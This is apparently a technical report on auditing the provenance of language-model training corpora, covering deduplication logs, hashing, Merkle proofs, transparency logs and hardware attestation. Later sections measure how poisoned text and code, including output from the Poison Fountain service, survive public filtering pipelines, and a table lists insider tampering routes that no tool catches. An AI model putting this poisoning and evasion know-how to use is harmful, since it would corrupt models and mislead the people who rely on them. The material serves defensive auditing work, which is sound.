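
The web contains many copies. When Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies from 38.7 billion filtered pages, 12.8 billion remained. Exact deduplication is easy to check, because two identical texts have the same hash. Near-copies, such as the same article under two different site headers, need a looser test.

Most large pipelines use MinHash. The software splits each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both combined. If they share 600 of 800, *s* is 0.75.

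Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long, so the software gives each document a short signature. It uses a hash function to turn every five-word sequence into a number and keeps only the smallest. The function assigns these numbers more or less at random, so each of the 800 sequences is equally likely to produce the smallest. The two documents get the same smallest number if it comes from a sequence they share, which happens with probability *s*.

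The software repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. It treats two documents as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one band agree. A given band agrees with probability s^r and fails to agree with probability 1 − s^r. All the bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues use 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8 (they call the bands buckets). If two documents are 75% alike, the chance that they agree on all 8 hashes in a band is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. The chance that they do so in none of the 14 bands is 0.90^14, or about 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance of a match, the same figure the paper gives. The paper also gives the chances for the other similarities below, except 50%, which is calculated from the same formula.

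| Similarity of two documents | Chance of a match with 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 85% | 98.8% |

The formula can also expose mistakes in documentation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier web dataset, gives its settings as 20 buckets of 450 hashes, while Penedo and colleagues describe the same settings as 450 buckets of 20. The second version is almost certainly right. With 20 buckets of 450, even documents that are 99% alike would match only about 20% of the time, which would make the step nearly useless. With 450 buckets of 20, documents that are 75% alike would match about 76% of the time.

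The pruning page turns out to have five near-copies:

```
record=41c7  step=minhash  bands=14x8  sequence=5 words
scope=CC-MAIN-2024-10  cluster=c88213  members=6
choice=random  seed=1107  keep
```

This entry shows that the software grouped six documents and kept this one, but not where the other five came from, so the auditor should ask for a list of the documents in every group. The address in the surviving record may not be where the text first appeared. Penedo and colleagues keep a random member of each group, while Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recently crawled. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a third approach, choosing by source priority, document quality and fixed tie-breaking rules. A random choice is the hardest to check, since nobody can repeat it without the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other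 languages, at least records how many documents were in each group.

A group can include pairs of documents that don't meet the similarity threshold. In FineWeb, if A matches C and B matches C, all three go in one group even if A and B don't match. Ettinger and colleagues check the similarity of pairs within each group afterwards. The Beam pipeline also compares the tokens themselves, but allows some false matches for speed.

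The scope field matters just as much. An auditor counting suspicious pages needs to know how the developer divided the corpus, because a "deduplicated" corpus can still contain many copies. Penedo and colleagues first compared documents across all 96 snapshots, which removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots. In one old snapshot they examined, the tenth that remained was worse than the data they had removed. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that never changes could appear in FineWeb up to 96 times. Ettinger and colleagues split their pool into 32 parts and searched for near-copies within each part. If the split was random, two near-copies had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part.

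Keeping the signatures would also help. At eight bytes per number, the signatures for 10 billion documents would take about 9 terabytes. An auditor could regroup the same 112 numbers into 28 bands of 4, which would match about 84% of document pairs that are 50% alike, instead of 5%. This would produce many more false matches to sort through, but an auditor looking for loosely reworded text might accept them.

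Finally, the log has to show the order of the steps. In their main text, Penedo and colleagues put deduplication before two sets of quality rules, but their datasheet lists it after them. If deduplication runs first, the copy it randomly keeps may fail a later rule, and the text is lost even though another copy would have passed. Running deduplication last avoids this because it chooses only among copies that have passed every rule.

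### Rewriting, mixing and tokenisation

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into clearer prose or into questions and answers. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, used one to turn posts from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. If a model rewrites the pruning page, the original can stay among the invented corpus's 9 billion web documents while the new version joins the 0.4 billion machine-written ones:

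```
record=a905  step=rewrite  parent=41c7  model_hash=5d1e...
prompt=qa_v3  out_hash=72c4...
```

The parent field is the important one because no hash connects the new text to the old. Without it, the text appears to originate with the model, even though it may still contain the original page's claims. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false beliefs. The auditor should request the parent identifier, the exact model and the prompt. The developer should keep the output, because running the model again may produce different text.

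Mixing then determines how often each document appears in training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% of a topic and used the top 5% seven times.

```
record=41c7  step=mix  topic=home  quality=20 of 20  copies=7
record=41c7  step=tokenise  tokens=1012  file=0388  start=61440377
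```

Copies affect the detection target. If the classifier put 36 planted documents in the top level, where each document is copied seven times, the model would train on planted text 252 times, just above the strict target of 250. Seven copies of one document may not have the same effect as seven different documents, but the auditor should know both the number of different planted documents and the total with copies.

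Many identifiers disappear during tokenisation, the conversion of text into the numbered pieces a model reads. The software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into equal lengths. Olmo 3's pretraining used lengths of 8,192 tokens, enough for about eight documents of average size in the invented corpus. Unless the developer saves an index of where each document starts, the training files are long rows of numbers. The auditor should request that index and test it by turning some of the numbers back into text.

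The index may also list text that the model was never trained on. Ettinger and colleagues prepared 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining but stopped training their 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion, leaving about 7% of the mix unused. They also say their released mixes are reconstructions, which list every document that contributed at least one token.

### Tracing a page in FineWeb to its capture

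*Anti-AI in the Wild* used these records to look for pages generated by Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of such pages. It took the address of one maze from Reddit and found that Common Crawl had captured 53 of its pages in four crawls during 2025.

They searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls and found one page from the maze. FineWeb's language filter had scored it 0.985 for English. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second, so the text in FineWeb came from the same fetch as the archived page. An outsider had established the chain of custody for this one document from the archive to the published dataset.

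The result also fits what the filters should have done. The crawl containing the page held 34 captures from the maze. When the researchers ran archived maze pages through their own copy of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived. At that rate, about one of the 34 captures would be expected to survive.

Searching for distinctive text would not have worked for Poison Fountain, one of the tools they studied. This service feeds crawlers deliberately faulty text and code, and it writes something new for each request. In 2,000 of its documents, every error the researchers confirmed by hand appeared only once. The address and time of a capture are still useful when the text never repeats.

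But the researchers knew which address to look for. Without that information, an auditor reading a log of surviving documents would have seen one English page among hundreds of millions. In a log of rejections, the auditor would have seen 33 more captures from the same site, a much better reason to look at it.

### Common gaps in the log

Counts that don't add up are the easiest problem to find. At each step, the number of documents going in should equal the number coming out plus the number removed. Ettinger and colleagues report that their rules and language filter reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. But the removals they list total 216.9 billion, which would leave 35.7 billion. The difference is three billion documents, which is 12 million times the strict detection target.

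The gap may be innocent, because the team probably calculated the table from a slightly larger pool than the one it reported. The length filters removed 103.4 billion documents, listed as 40.42% of the pool, which implies a starting pool of about 255.8 billion. Subtracting 216.9 billion from that leaves 38.9 billion, close to the reported result. Outsiders can work this out only because the team published so much detail. An auditor who finds a gap like this should ask the developer to explain it and to provide the identifiers behind each count.

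Exact counts make much smaller gaps visible. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), which describes a small educational corpus, reports that its filters received 9,653,444 records and kept 2,961,947. Its duplicate search indexed 3,312,229 documents and recorded 52,995,632 bands. That is exactly 16 bands each for 3,312,227 documents, two fewer than it indexed. Perhaps the other two were too short to produce a signature. An auditor could ask about them, but not if the counts had been rounded to the nearest hundred million.

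Document counts can also hide large changes in the text. The last deduplication step shrank Dolma 3's web pool from 9.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion, about 1%. But it removed 14% of the bytes, because it cut repeated passages out of documents that stayed in the pool. The log should therefore record bytes or tokens as well.

A step can go wrong even when its counts reconcile. Hugging Face (2024), the company that maintains FineWeb, reprocessed 11 snapshots after finding a bug in the deduplication. It explained that the software had mixed up its files between two steps, so it had removed the right number of documents but not the duplicates it had identified. Removing the correct documents left more text, because the largest groups of duplicates contained shorter documents than average.

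Checking totals would not have caught this, but checking a small sample of identifiers would have. The auditor picks 20 groups of two duplicates and checks that exactly one document from each group remains. If the software had removed documents without regard to the groups, each group would have at most a one in two chance of passing, and the chance of all 20 passing would be less than one in a million.

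Hugging Face published the first version of FineWeb on 21 April 2024 and a corrected version on 31 May. A developer who downloaded it between those dates has the faulty snapshots, so the log entry should give the version, the download date and the file hashes as well as the name "FineWeb".

To find lost identifiers, the auditor works backwards, drawing 300 documents at random from the final training files and trying to trace each one to an archive record, a purchased file or a parent document. If all 300 can be traced, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than 1% of the corpus is untraceable. In the invented corpus, that could still be 100 million documents. Any documents that can't be traced may share a source or a processing date, which usually points to the step where the identifiers disappeared.

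Manual exclusions are harder to notice because they often happen outside the pipeline. Hugging Face removed "specific domains" from FineWeb after receiving a cease-and-desist notice, and recorded the removal in the dataset's list of changes. A developer under similar pressure might delete the files without recording it. The auditor can look for documents that passed every logged step but are missing from the final corpus, and group them by site. If one site accounts for thousands of them, somebody probably removed them by hand, and the auditor should ask who did it, when and why. There may be a good legal reason, but the developer may also have found something suspicious on the site and removed only the pages it noticed.

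## Checking that the log and the files have not been altered

A developer who removed a suspicious site by hand could also delete the log entries that would reveal the removal. According to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), people can edit an unprotected log, or generate a new one after training, without leaving evidence. A log fabricated the week before the audit might even look better than a real one, because its counts would add up. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the records were made at the time of the work and have not been changed since.

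### File hashes and signed manifests

The simplest protection is a hash of every file. SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The auditor records the hashes when the developer approves the corpus and computes them again later. If a file was swapped in between, its hash will be different. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes. At four bytes per token, the invented corpus holds about 40 terabytes of text. One processor would take about 33 hours to hash it at five minutes per 100 gigabytes.

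Common Crawl's payload digests use SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. There is no known way to alter an existing page and keep its SHA-1 hash, but somebody could prepare two pages with the same hash in advance. The developer should therefore also compute a SHA-256 hash when downloading the page.

A list of hashes doesn't reveal tampering if an intruder can edit the list too. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a signed manifest. The developer lists every file with its hash and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them. An intruder would need the private key to swap a file unnoticed.

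A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. If a developer signs a manifest that leaves out a purchased dataset, or declares that the corpus contains no forum posts when it does, the signature will still verify. CoSAI accepts this and leaves users to decide whose claims to trust, and to trust a signer less after a false claim. The signature does stop the developer from later denying that it made the claim.

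The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) sets a standard for signed manifests that first became popular in photography and journalism. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these manifests to datasets and models. A photograph's manifest can be embedded in the image file, but a text dataset needs a separate one. A top-level manifest can list many files with their addresses and hashes. If the dataset arrives compressed, the manifest for the unpacked file lists the compressed file as an ingredient, so an auditor can link the two. The guidance also suggests separate lists for training, test and evaluation data, since someone could poison a model by moving documents between them.

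C2PA presents these manifests as a defence against data poisoning, but they defend only against poisoning that happens after signing. Software that edits a signed photograph can also sign the result, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this requires trusting the editing software. The same problem applies to text pipelines, which edit almost every page they keep.

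### Merkle trees and a worked inclusion proof

A Merkle tree lets a developer prove that one document is in a file without handing over the whole file, which a single hash of the file can't do. The software hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash, called the root, remains. Changing any document changes the root.

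Suppose the corpus had only eight documents and the orchard's pruning page were the third. The auditor already holds the root. The developer supplies the page and three hashes, and the auditor does the rest:

```
L3      = hash of the pruning page
H(3-4)  = hash of L3 and L4            developer supplies L4
H(1-4)  = hash of H(1-2) and H(3-4)    developer supplies H(1-2)
H(1-8)  = hash of H(1-4) and H(5-8)    developer supplies H(5-8)
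```

If H(1-8) equals the root, the page belongs to the corpus the developer committed to. To pass off a different page, someone would need another text with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one for SHA-256.

Proving that one document is in a corpus of eight takes three hashes because 2³ is 8, and each doubling of the corpus adds one more. For a corpus of a billion documents, the proof takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. For the invented corpus of 10 billion documents, it takes 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

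The tree can also protect the documents' histories. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the hash for each training example covers its text, source and licence, and a fingerprint of its preprocessing. If the pruning page's hash covered its log entries in the same way, nobody could later change the page's recorded address without changing the root.

Random sampling is much safer if the developer commits to the root and the number of documents before the auditor chooses which positions to read. The developer then can't replace an embarrassing document on the auditor's list with a clean one. The proofs for a million documents would total about 1.1 gigabytes, and handling them would take far less work than reading the documents.

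Proving that a document is absent is harder. An ordinary Merkle tree offers no short proof that a banned site contributed nothing, so the auditor would need the full list of sources. The tree's root also can't show what happened in training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes it as binding the trainer to the dataset used, but says that such records don't prove the training was computed correctly. A developer could commit to one corpus and train on another, so some audits need proofs about the training run itself.

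### Transparency logs and outside witnesses

A developer who keeps the only copy of the root can replace it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes publishing the root to an outside append-only log and having the training program check the dataset against that root before loading anything. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* applies the same idea to pipeline logs, putting only the root on a blockchain and keeping the bulky entries elsewhere.

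A transparency log is itself a Merkle tree, to which the operator may only add entries. Each time it grows, the operator signs the new root and the number of entries. A short list of hashes, called a consistency proof, then shows that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the operator rewrites an old entry, no valid proof exists, and anyone who saved an earlier root can discover the change. The open-source signing project Sigstore runs such a log, called Rekor. Sigstore's signing certificates expire quickly, but its *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a proof of inclusion in the log lets people verify a signature after the certificate has expired.

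A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to the auditor and the other to a buyer. Each tree would be consistent with its own earlier versions. Independent organisations called witnesses prevent this by checking each new root against the last one they signed, then adding their own signatures. If there are five witnesses and three must sign each root, the operator could get two conflicting trees approved only if at least one witness signed both.

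Witnesses don't check whether entries are true or whether they agree with each other. A developer could register two different roots for the same version of a dataset and give one to each client. The log would preserve both entries, but someone would have to search for them to find the conflict. Searching the log wouldn't reveal a source that the developer had left out.

### Signed records of each step

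Hashes identify files but don't show how one file was made from another. With in-toto, a framework for recording software production, whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. The pipeline's owner also states in advance who may perform each step and in what order. If someone slips 250 documents into the invented corpus between the language filter and deduplication, the files entering deduplication won't match the files that left the filter.

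SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how a particular file was produced. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists what its provenance record contains: the file, the system that built it, the build's definition and settings, and whatever the build depended on. For a filtered dataset, that would include the filter's version and thresholds. A signed record can correctly describe a badly chosen filter, and the paper warns that such a record should not automatically count as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

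The developer has an interest in what these records contain, so it matters who writes them. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that acts as a neutral third party and writes the records itself. Users can upload data and settings but can't run their own code. Writing the records took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were tiny jobs, and the platform supports only classification and regression, so it is far from ready for a language model. The team also says the platform doesn't check data for quality or intent, so a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass.

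### Trusted hardware

An administrator could modify the filter and let it sign its records as usual. Trusted hardware makes this much harder. The processor isolates a program from the administrator and the rest of the machine, and hashes the program as it loads. It then uses a key that ordinary software can't read to sign a report containing that hash. The auditor compares the reported hash with that of the code they reviewed, and a mismatch means different code ran.

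The auditor must then trust the chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) observes that this shifts trust to the hardware vendor and to whoever checks the reports. Attackers have also found ways to extract secrets from such chips by watching their timing or other side effects, and even a chip that hasn't been compromised will run a bad filter as written.

### Atlas and the work that followed

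*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines most of these tools into one system, built at Intel Labs. Each pipeline step runs in trusted hardware, while a program called the attestation client runs alongside the pipeline and hashes everything that enters or leaves the step. The client signs a record of the step and sends it to a transparency log. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back to its data.

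The log also stores "golden values", the hashes of files known to be good. A verification service checks the signatures, compares the files with these values, examines the hardware reports, and then follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that computing providers, model-sharing sites and even the model's producer may be dishonest, but they trust the log's operator to hold accurate golden values. An auditor should therefore ask who decided that a dataset's hash was good, and why.

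The team tried the prototype on two pipelines. One fine-tuned BERT, a language model much older and smaller than today's chatbots. The other fine-tuned a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, in versions built on two models of about two billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all tests, and reusing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. The team calls these measurements preliminary and doesn't give the running times. For security, the team reasoned through the threats but didn't report any attacks on the prototype. Neither case study involved cleaning a web corpus, the part a provenance auditor would most want tested.

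Atlas also couldn't attest to what happened on graphics processors (GPUs), where most training takes place. Spoczynski and Melara's follow-up moved the hashing onto GPUs and connected it to Atlas's command-line tool, but their table of features lists hardware attestation as dependent on future Intel technology. They also say current systems lack an efficient way to link attestations about training data to the resulting model.

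Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, included the GPU in their checks by using an NVIDIA H100, which can attest to its own configuration. They also criticised Atlas for hashing whole files, because a large dataset stays on an ordinary disk during training and someone could change it after it is hashed but before the program reads it. Their system instead hashes each record as the program reads it.

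Training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash changes with the order. PAL\*M turns each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the final value depends only on which records the program read. Including the position reveals any attempt to give the program one record in place of another.

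The method adds little time to training but much more to data cleaning. Training GPT-2, a small language model, took 425 minutes instead of 401. Calculating statistics over a dataset of 74 million records took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. (The paper gives the overhead as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the longer total.) Measuring one record took about 2.5 milliseconds. At that rate, one pass over the invented corpus would occupy one processor core for about 290 days, or a thousand cores for seven hours. That would be practical for a few important steps. For datasets that fit in protected memory, one ordinary hash was enough, and the extra time was under half a percent.

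Vandendriessche and colleagues object that systems like Atlas tie users to special hardware. Their own platform avoids this by restricting what users can run, so a developer has to choose between buying particular chips and giving up custom code.

### How often anyone signs a dataset

Model signing has made progress. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. *Case Study* (2025), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signed models as people uploaded them.

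Dataset signing is still mostly a plan. CoSAI says its approach can extend to datasets "once the software components are in place", and Sigstore also describes datasets as a future extension. *From Model to Trust*, a 2025 SciPy talk, presented a version that covers datasets. An Internet-Draft by Sharif proposes signed attestations for training corpora, but it is one person's work and not a standard.

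Voluntary signing was rare even for models in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted about 1,240 signed changes among 2.02 million on Hugging Face that year, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a registry of Java software that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one, though more than a quarter of the signatures failed verification, mostly because of expired or missing keys. These figures predate NVIDIA's programme, and there appears to be no similar count for datasets. Still, the figures suggest that signing becomes common when a registry requires it, and that auditors should verify signatures instead of just noting that they exist.

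The auditor should therefore expect no signature for most of the 0.6 billion inherited or bought documents in the invented corpus, and will have to rely on published hashes or a copy that somebody else downloaded. If the owner won't share the data, tools such as Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) can compare compact fingerprints of two datasets. Hashes that accompany lists of web addresses help detect pages that changed before someone downloaded them.

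### When an insider controls both the pipeline and the log

An insider who both runs the pipeline and writes the log can make false records that agree with each other from the start. Suppose this insider wants to add 250 documents, the strict detection target, to the invented corpus. The chance of catching the insider depends on where and when they add the documents.

| What the insider does | What would reveal it |
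|---|---|
| Rewrites the log after training | A root recorded in an outside log before training |
| Adds documents between two attested steps | One step's output doesn't match the next step's input |
| Adds "web pages" with invented archive identifiers | Looking up the identifiers in Common Crawl |
| Changes a real page's text during extraction | Extracting the text again from the archived page |
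| Adds machine-written documents before the first hash | None of these tools |
| Trains on a source that appears in no record | Possibly tests of the model, but none of these tools |

An insider would struggle to hide tampering in web documents that came from Common Crawl, because the insider doesn't control the archive. The auditor can use software to look up all 9 billion identifiers rather than a sample. Extracting all the text again would take far more work, but the auditor could do it for sites that look suspicious.

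An insider can more easily hide additions among the 0.4 billion machine-written documents, since no outside copy exists. If the developer commits to them once, on a Friday, the insider can add documents all week before that and every later check will succeed. If the pipeline commits to each batch as soon as the model has written it, the insider has only minutes to add any. Anything added later needs a new commitment, which will appear in the outside log with a later date. CoSAI similarly recommends signing models both at the end of training and at publication, because an insider could tamper with them in between.

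The person who runs the pipeline shouldn't hold the signing key. Another team can keep it in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. Before signing, that team's software should check that the inputs match the previous step's outputs and that the code listed in the hardware report is approved, because signing whatever the pipeline sends would achieve little. A dishonest operator would then need an accomplice or a way to compromise a second system.

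The research prototypes don't yet separate these roles well. Vandendriessche and colleagues use a single key to sign everything on their platform, so anyone who stole it could forge records for every user. They suggest giving each organisation its own key. The Atlas prototype runs the verification service in the same component as the attestation client. That was easier to build, but an auditor should run verification on a machine the developer doesn't control.

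The auditor should also fetch the commitments directly from the outside log and compare their dates with the start of training. If the first commitment came two weeks into the run, it can't show what the corpus contained during those two weeks.

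## Why a clean log does not show that the content is clean

A log can pass every check even if the corpus contains 250 planted documents, because the software can log each of them correctly. If the log's counts add up, its hashes match the files, and the developer published each commitment before training began, the auditor can rely on it as a record of what the software did to each document.

### What a log entry depends on

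Two gardening pages might recommend painting pruning cuts with the same brand of sealant, one written by a gardener who likes the product and the other by the company that sells it, so that language models would recommend it. If both pages are in fluent English, with ordinary punctuation and little repetition, both pass the filters. Their log entries would have different hashes, addresses and scores, but both would record the decision as "keep".

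A pipeline computes each log entry from the page's content and address, the time of capture, and the developer's rules. A few steps, such as deduplication, also use other documents. The motive of the page's author isn't an input, so it can affect the log only if it changes the page in a way that some rule measures. If planted text and ordinary text both pass the rules, they leave the same kind of log.

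The log therefore can't contain more evidence of planting than the captured pages, addresses and dates the software started from. Someone who read all of those without missing anything would know at least as much as someone who read the log, and might still be unable to tell the company's page from the gardener's.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that without assumptions about what normal data looks like, nobody can distinguish a backdoor's trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The resulting model was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag one.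 They also describe a backdoor that nobody planted, in which adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball".

Every detection method therefore needs an assumption, and each assumption can fail. Some methods assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the model's answers most. Their method worked against a range of standard image backdoors. But to measure strength directly, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a small image collection. In practice they use an approximation that needs less computation, but even that has not been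 tested on trillions of tokens of text.

Quality filters rest on an assumption too, which is that bad content looks bad. Developers built the filters to remove spam and clutter, and the assumption holds reasonably well for spam.

### The odds calculation

How much should a clean log reassure anybody? Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds, where odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 20%. If "contaminated" means that the corpus contains planted text, then

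odds after a clean log = odds before × P(clean log if contaminated) / P(clean log if not)

The fraction on the right measures the strength of the evidence. If contaminated and uncontaminated corpora are equally likely to produce a clean log, the fraction is 1 and a clean log leaves the odds of contamination unchanged. If contaminated corpora were only a hundredth as likely as uncontaminated ones to produce a clean log, it would cut those odds by a factor of 100. The auditor and the client can agree on the fraction even if they disagree about the starting odds.

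The same rule applies to a single document, where the fraction is the survival rate of planted documents divided by that of ordinary ones. Researchers can measure both rates by running a pipeline on text whose origin they know.

### Poison Fountain and the code filters

*Anti-AI in the Wild* did this with the output of Poison Fountain, a service launched publicly in January 2026 that sends crawlers faulty text and code. Website owners can set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to the service, so that crawlers receive generated material instead of the site's own pages. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the service's stated aim to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and cites an anonymous source who says the project's members work for major US AI companies.

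Landymore wondered how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. Uptake looks small so far. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl captured 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own address. The researchers also checked one independent site that used the service and found no captures. Other sites may be using it without announcing it, but 14 is far below the strict target of 250.

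Filtering out the service's content is harder. In August 2026, the researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service. Of these, 1,003 were code and 968 were text, and they set aside the other 29, which were mixed or unreadable. Three of the researchers checked 322 documents by hand for calls to functions that don't exist, misuse of real functions, false factual claims and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One piece of code was valid except that two branches were swapped, so it discarded a value when there was one and tried to save it when there wasn't.

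The researchers ran the Poison Fountain code through the cleaning steps of StarCoder2, an open project that trains models to write software. These steps remove near-copies, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. For comparison, the researchers also ran 2,000 unfiltered files from 104 GitHub repositories. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of the GitHub code.

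The fraction is therefore 0.936/0.950, or 0.985. If one code file in 1,000 was planted before filtering, about one in 1,015 of the files that pass the filter is planted. This improvement may be due to chance, because the gap of 1.4 percentage points between 0.936 and 0.950 has a margin of error of about 1.8 points with samples of this size.

The filters didn't remove the worse code either. Of the audited code documents, 66.5% had a defect before filtering, compared with 65.2% of those that survived, a difference of about two documents. None of the steps runs the code or checks its logic. Adding a check for missing software libraries probably wouldn't help, since Poison Fountain code had a lower rate of unresolved library references (3.0%) than The Stack (10.0%), a curated collection of real code.

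A log stays just as clean when some planted files fail, because rejections are normal. Somebody who expected to lose 6.4% of their files could plant 267 instead of 250, and the 17 rejections would not stand out among the one in twenty ordinary files that also fail. For the corpus as a whole, the fraction is therefore practically 1. Multiplying 0.985 by itself 250 times gives 0.02, but that calculation starts from 250 particular files that all passed, so it does not show that a clean log almost rules out 250 planted files.

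This experiment has limits. StarCoder2 collects files from repositories, while Poison Fountain serves web crawlers, so the test assumes that somebody uploads the code. The researchers tested public pipelines rather than any company's private one. They also didn't train a model on the output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the code would do any damage. The service keeps changing, with 11 new versions of its generator announced between February and June 2026. The survival rate does at least seem to hold for material that crawlers have captured, since all ten of the service's code documents in Common Crawl passed the same filters.

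### Text filters and the choice of comparison

The results for text are less clear. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines on Poison Fountain text, 1,904 unfiltered captures from Common Crawl, and 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation.

| Text | Survived FineWeb | Survived C4 | Survived DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Common Crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
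| Common Crawl, English only | 33.2% | 46.8% | Under 1% |
| Technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

(The paper doesn't give the English figure for DCLM, but it follows from the share of captures that pass DCLM's language filter, which is 24.3%.)

Poison Fountain text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than Common Crawl text as a whole, mostly because it is in English. Both pipelines keep only English, and just 28.1% of the captures were in English. With all captures as the baseline, a document's odds of being planted would rise by a factor of 1.5 if it passed FineWeb and 3.3 if it passed C4. With only English captures as the baseline, the factors are 0.39 for FineWeb and 1.09 for C4.

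Either comparison can be correct if the starting odds refer to the same set of documents. Suppose there is one planted English page for every million ordinary captures. Removing the other languages leaves about 281,000 ordinary pages, which raises the odds to 3.6 in a million. FineWeb's remaining filters multiply that by 0.39, giving 1.4 in a million. Starting from all captures and multiplying by 1.5 gives nearly the same answer. Estimating the odds among English pages and then multiplying by 1.5 would be wrong, because it counts the language filter twice. An auditor of an English corpus already knows that every document passed that filter, so they should use the English comparison.

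On that comparison, passing FineWeb cuts the odds of planting by about 60%. But a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Most of that text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the rule removes real documentation too. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text written in this style and 0.3% of the real documentation, so for a page of technical documentation, passing FineWeb makes the odds of planting about five times higher. That figure is rough because only a handful of documents survived in either group.

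FineWeb's filters kept 27 of the 158 audited text documents, and 23 of those 27 (85.2%) had a defect, compared with 69.6% before filtering. Twenty-seven documents are too few to show that the filters raise the defect rate, but there is no sign that they lower it.

Learned quality classifiers can make the problem worse by passing poisoned text more often than real pages. On its own, DCLM's classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of real English pages, a ratio of 3.8. This is probably because the classifier favours text that reads like an explanation, as Poison Fountain's output does. It also passed 89.7% of the output of Iocaine, a crawler trap whose pages consist of titles, metadata and links with no article. In the full pipeline, earlier rules remove the Iocaine pages before the classifier scores them.

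### Paired examples and language models as judges

Poison Fountain text differs from ordinary web pages in subject, style and accuracy, so the two are hard to compare. The researchers therefore also tested three published sets of poisoned examples, each paired with its clean original. One set contained 445 film reviews for a text classifier, another 180 pieces of code for a code-completion model, and the third 2,000 examples of preference data for a chat model. Earlier experiments had shown that all three sets could change a model's behaviour.

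In every test, the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions were within 6.4 percentage points of each other. For the film reviews, each of the three text pipelines kept the same share of both versions. For the preference data, the poisoned version's survival rate ranged from 5.9 points below the clean version's to 6.4 points above it, depending on the pipeline.

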